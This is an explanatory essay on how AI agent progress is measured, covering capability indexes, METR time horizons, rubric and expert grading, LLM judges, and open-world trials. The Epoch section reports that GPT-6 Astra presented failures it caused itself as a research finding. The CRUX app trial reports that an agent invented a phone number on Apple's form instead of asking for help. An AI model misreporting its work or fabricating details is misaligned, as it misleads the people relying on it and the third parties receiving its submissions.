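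The index is less useful for ranking models with similar scores. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. Epoch AI later put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a 90% interval of 159.0 to 164.9. Fable 5's interval is 159.3 to 165.8, so the two models may well be equally capable. GPT-5.5 Pro's score also changed between the two dates. Epoch AI explains that scores can shift slightly even for models with no new results, because each update refits all the data.

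A single number also leaves out differences between kinds of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges this. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If Epoch AI added more coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise in the index without having changed.

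Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for math, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show how much a model's index score depends on the choice of benchmarks. But its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these indexes to compare long-term progress in different fields, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

Ho and colleagues also used their linked scale to look for changes in the speed of progress, and found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward, on the paper's original scale. No single benchmark they used covers the whole period well. However, when they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A real acceleration is plausible, but this method alone is weak evidence for it.

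### METR's longer tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, according to METR's fitted curve. METR can add new tasks to this scale without anchors, as long as it knows how long they take people.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its suite. It changed 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

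METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their harness, and some had never been among the leading models. The table shows four of the models with estimates from both versions.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
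| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Progress looked faster because the older models' horizons shrank and the newer ones' grew. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations, which helped to keep the results similar.

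METR had also moved to new testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes most of the changes in its published estimates to the new tasks and random variation, and relatively little to the software.

Costa compared the old and new estimates for seven of the models and found that the differences between models were larger on the new version. If one model's horizon was ten times another's on version 1.0, the ratio was typically about 16 on version 1.1. So METR can't convert old estimates by multiplying them all by the same number. Seven models are also too few to find the right conversion precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant multiple would take about 31 models, if their estimates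 were as noisy and spread out as those for these seven.

The new suite soon became too easy, and METR described it as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report. As a suite approaches saturation, the estimates depend more on statistical choices. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which cut some recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

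### Errors over several replacements

Errors accumulate when a team links each new suite only to the one before it. Getting from CursorBench 3.0 to 4.1 this way would take four links. If each has an independent standard error of 0.3 units, the standard error of the whole chain is

0.3 × √4 = 0.6 units

That is about 15 points for a system that scores near 50%. Errors that always go in the same direction accumulate faster. If leaked anchors add 0.2 units of false progress at each link, four links add 0.8.

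A team can limit this by keeping one early version of its system in working order and running it on every new suite, which gives a direct comparison with the starting point. The FDA similarly advises comparing each new version of a device with the original. A team that uses hosted models could run the early version on a model with openly published weights, since a provider can't retire a copy that the team keeps. The early version may eventually fail nearly every task, so the team should add a stronger reference system while both can still pass some of them.

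## Measuring progress on open-ended tasks

Running an old and a new system on the same suite shows which one passes more tasks, but only if someone can define a pass. That is easy for a refund of $54.04. It is much harder for open-ended tasks, such as a plan to reduce the shop's returns, a floor plan or a research project. These tasks have many acceptable results, take expertise to judge, and may require whoever does them to change the question. Agents are taking on more of this work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

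*DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from the data company Surge AI, includes a case in which Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that Anna would stop meeting this rule around the end of August 2027, because a seller must normally have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. Anna hadn't asked about a deadline, but a good accountant would have mentioned it in case the sale was delayed.

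### What a fixed rubric gets wrong

Someone writing a rubric from Anna's question might ask whether the agent compared the two dates, applied the residence rule correctly and explained its answer. The agent would get full marks. Hasanbeig and colleagues call a rubric like this incomplete. They call a criterion unfair if it demands something the task doesn't require.

An unfair criterion can penalize a better approach. Suppose the shop asks an agent how to reduce returns of pet beds. The rubric gives one point each for finding the main cause, proposing a return fee, estimating the savings, drafting an announcement and planning for complaints. One agent does all of this competently and scores five, although its fee would annoy customers. Another reads the customers' comments, discovers that the size chart is wrong and recommends correcting it. It earns only the point for finding the main cause,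 even though its recommendation would solve the problem.

Comparing different attempts can expose both faults, as it does in RubricCraft. But rewriting the rubric is a form of criteria drift, so the shop then has to regrade the old attempts.

### Comparing AI work with a professional's

An expert looking at two finished pieces of work can often say which is better without a list of criteria. OpenAI used this method in GDPval, which it released in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their work along with what they had produced. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which. The score is

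(wins + ties) ÷ comparisons

On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at the time, 47.6%. If the experts never called a tie, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 50%.

A high score still wouldn't mean that a model could do the whole job. A February 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Publications* page concludes that progress on "economic value" benchmarks will correlate with usefulness, but that the benchmarks' tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that benchmarks shouldn't choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for tracking the strongest models,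 but not for estimating how AI will affect most people's jobs.

The Remote Labor Index uses larger jobs. Its 240 projects are real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. For each one, human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

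When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). GDPval had produced a score of 47.6% a month earlier, so the result of a comparison with professionals depends heavily on which work the test includes. Rates on the index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

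Chance can't explain a rise this large, since a rate of 41.3% on 240 projects has a standard error of about 3 points. But some of the rise may come from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, still used human evaluators in July but had changed much of the rest:

- It ran each model in a coding agent from the model's own developer and added a tool for operating graphical software. The agents worked on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs.
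- Each project could take up to 24 hours, with a powerful graphics chip if necessary.
- A separate agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.
- The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved the results but gives no separate figure for its effect. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore combines better models with a better harness and more resources. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% may also have several causes. Separating them would require running Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 with the same harness, budget and evaluators. If Fable 5 scored 25% under the newer model's conditions, about 9 points of that rise would come from the conditions.

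Anthropic's figures for other recent models suggest that scores depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, roughly half of Fable 5.2's score.

Nobody should expect the rate to reach 100%, because even a second freelancer would sometimes do worse work than the first. Without a measured human score, it's hard to say how far 41.3% is from ordinary professional performance.

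New projects would also be hard to match to the old ones by difficulty. METR's time horizon, discussed in the previous section, is based on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates didn't fall as human working time rose. Models could finish some digital art in minutes instead of the hours a person would need, but they couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

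### Replacing the experts with a model

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often replace it with an LLM judge. Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report GDPval results from GDPval-AA, a version with automatic grading. The firm Artificial Analysis launched it with a judge that compared models' outputs with each other and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one model leads another by 100 points, the judge should prefer its work in

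1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−100 ÷ 400)) = 64%

of comparisons. This is a different measurement from the original GDPval score. A model can lead by 100 points when both models' work is excellent, or when a client would reject both.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. But a grader's average accuracy on older models doesn't show how well it will grade new ones.

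The Center for AI Safety tested this by building a judge that opened the AI's and the professional's files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It adjusted the judge's threshold so that the acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate, then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
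| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every good deliverable from GPT-5.5, it must also have accepted at least

(17.9 − 6.25) ÷ (100 − 6.25) = 12%

of the bad ones. For the earlier models, the figure was at most 3%. A team that corrected the new scores using the judge's old error rates would still have greatly overestimated the new models.

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator but delivered a malformed 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the problem, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. Newer models may therefore get better at producing work that looks right before judges get better at checking it.

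The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A team could use a judge like this to track relative progress and have experts grade a fresh sample from each new model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a judge that compares AI work with human work needs extra checking.

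### An organization's own standard

A company considering an AI system for its own work can ask whether it would accept the result from an employee, rather than what professionals in general would accept. Epoch AI has tried this with its own tasks.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

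In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An experiment like that could meet many criteria about format and analysis and still be misleading.

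In the next round, in November, two models that roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a surprising difference on Epoch AI's own work. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, which had set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

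A gap this large could matter a lot to a company choosing between the two models, but small tests are imprecise. Suppose a test has 11 tasks, like the October one, and the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap is then

25 ÷ √11 = 7.5 points

A 17-point difference would probably be real, but its true size could easily be 5 or 30 points. The result also reflects what Epoch AI wants from its staff, so an advertising agency might prefer the other model.

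In software, the maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts set a similar standard. A benchmark's hidden tests check whether a fix works, but maintainers also care whether the code is easy to understand and fits the rest of the project. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is graded as a whole rather than by an algorithm. In a 2026 METR study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. If that held for an agent that passed 70% of the tasks, only about 35% of its attempts would be acceptable as written. But some rejected fixes may need only small corrections, and human programmers also revise their work after a review.

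Some open-ended work has a measurable result, which makes it possible to leave the method open without relying on anyone's taste. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents try to invent a new way of training AI models. The score is the agent's improvement as a share of the improvement from a technique in a recent paper. If the original method scores 50, the paper's technique scores 70 and the agent's scores 53, the agent gets

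(53 − 50) ÷ (70 − 50) = 15%

The best actual result was also 15%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. An agent that found a better technique than the paper's would score above 100%, so an approach nobody expected can still get credit. But the test works only for models that haven't seen the paper, and a single paper can't represent all AI research.

### Open-world evaluations

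All these tests require somebody to prepare a set of tasks that many models can attempt under the same conditions. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent gets a long, real task, attempts it once or a few times, and people closely read what it did. They classify evaluations on five dimensions:

- Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
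- Complexity and duration: whether the work has many connected steps and would take a person days or weeks.
- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough to inspect each one closely.
- Human intervention: whether people can help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.
- Method: whether the evaluation relies mainly on reading logs instead of a single score.

An evaluation doesn't need all five features to count as open-world. For example, Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler in an isolated environment at a cost of about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues include this evaluation because it was one long task with human intervention and close analysis.

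A capable agent may get stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. Nobody can fix such problems by hand across hundreds of tasks, so a benchmark may record a failure that is weak evidence about the agent's ability. Human help makes sense in a single trial, where someone can solve the CAPTCHA, record the intervention and let the agent continue.

For the first trial in their CRUX project, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They already knew agents could write code and were more interested in the paperwork, including a privacy policy, certificates, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. The researchers first spent about eight hours on setup and did two dry runs that stopped short of submission.

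The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 went to development and submission. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check, cutting the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

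People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the harness. The other was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had already provided.

More worryingly, the logs recorded that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. It could have asked for help, as it had with the login details. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the number. A grader that checked only whether Apple had published the app would have missed the invented number.

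Apple's approval was also a weak test of quality. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the trial didn't show whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this method. Other researchers can't reproduce a trial exactly, partly because websites change, and two attempts by one agent may differ more than attempts by two different agents. Judging the work takes experts a lot of time. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers may miss something important even with automated help. Intervention also makes it harder to decide how much credit the agent deserves. For example, the researchers counted the crash as an infrastructure fault, but say this was a judgment call. They published the full logs so that others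 could check their conclusions.

Further CRUX trials are planned on AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks. These should show whether the method works beyond app publishing, but comparing results across such different tasks will be difficult.

### Three claims about an agent

It takes different evidence to show that an agent can do a task, that it does the task reliably, and that it has improved on its predecessor. People often treat a successful demonstration as evidence of all three.

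One well-documented success is enough to show that an agent can do a task. The app trial supports this claim for publishing an app, provided the avoidable intervention is noted. Telling the agent about the evaluation doesn't weaken the evidence much, since the agent still had to publish the app. But one success is very weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 5% success rate could also succeed on a single attempt.

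To be 95% confident that the success rate is above 95%, a team would need 59 successes in a row. At $1,000 each, 59 app trials would cost $59,000 and put 59 unwanted apps in Apple's queue. Similarly, METR says it doesn't publish time horizons at 99% reliability partly because of the number of extra tasks required.

A high average score doesn't show that an agent is reliable. An agent could score 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index by completing the same 99 projects every time, or by completing every project about two times in five. Only repeated attempts at each project would show the difference.

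Showing that one agent is better than another requires testing both on the same tasks under the same conditions. One trial of each agent is far too few, because two equally good agents can easily get different results.

| Method | Can the agent do it? | Does it do it reliably? | Is it better than its predecessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison | Yes | Only with repeated attempts | Yes, if the conditions match |
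| Automatic grading | Only if people check the successes | Only if people also check the judge | Often, since rankings can survive the judge's mistakes |
| An organization's own standard | Yes, for that organization | Only with repeated attempts | Only for large differences if there are few tasks |
| Open-world evaluation | Yes, with the human help recorded | No | Rarely |

How good a result looks also depends on what it is compared with. Reactions to Anthropic's C compiler were polarized because it was impressive compared with what earlier agents could do but poor compared with what an expert would build. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating before a trial starts what a success would show, which would help avoid that argument.

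### A fixed core for changing trials

A team that tests its agent only on new open-ended tasks will keep learning what the agent can do, but won't know how fast it is improving. The team can measure the rate of improvement by repeating a small core set of tasks alongside the new ones.

The shop might choose ten core tasks, including the question about pet beds, and give the old and new agents three attempts at each. That produces 60 results. If an expert needs 20 minutes to judge each one, grading takes 20 hours. The experts shouldn't know which agent produced which result, and the team can mix in some results from earlier rounds to check whether the experts have become stricter.

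The shop could also give the new agent one large job each quarter, such as moving the shop's product pages to a different website. If the agent succeeds, the shop learns that the job is possible. The core results then help it decide whether the agent has improved generally or the shop just hadn't tried this job before.

A team can sometimes add part of an expensive trial to the core. In the app trial, everything up to submission cost $25 and took 45 minutes. A team could repeat that part 20 times for about $500, stopping where Kapoor and colleagues did in their dry runs. It could then compare how often two agents finish, how much help they need and whether they invent information. It could still run the full process, including Apple's review, occasionally.

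Failures found by reading logs should also lead to new core tasks. After the incident with the phone number, a team could write several tasks in which a form requires a detail that the agent doesn't have. The correct response is to ask for the detail, and a grader can check whether the agent did so even when the rest of the work is open-ended.

The core will eventually become too easy, and removing a mastered task can hide progress. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt. If an agent averages 65% on 11 tasks and 100% on a twelfth, dropping the twelfth lowers its average from 68% to 65% even though the agent hasn't changed. The team should recalculate the old agent's average without the task before comparing it with the new agent's, and keep running the task as a regression test.
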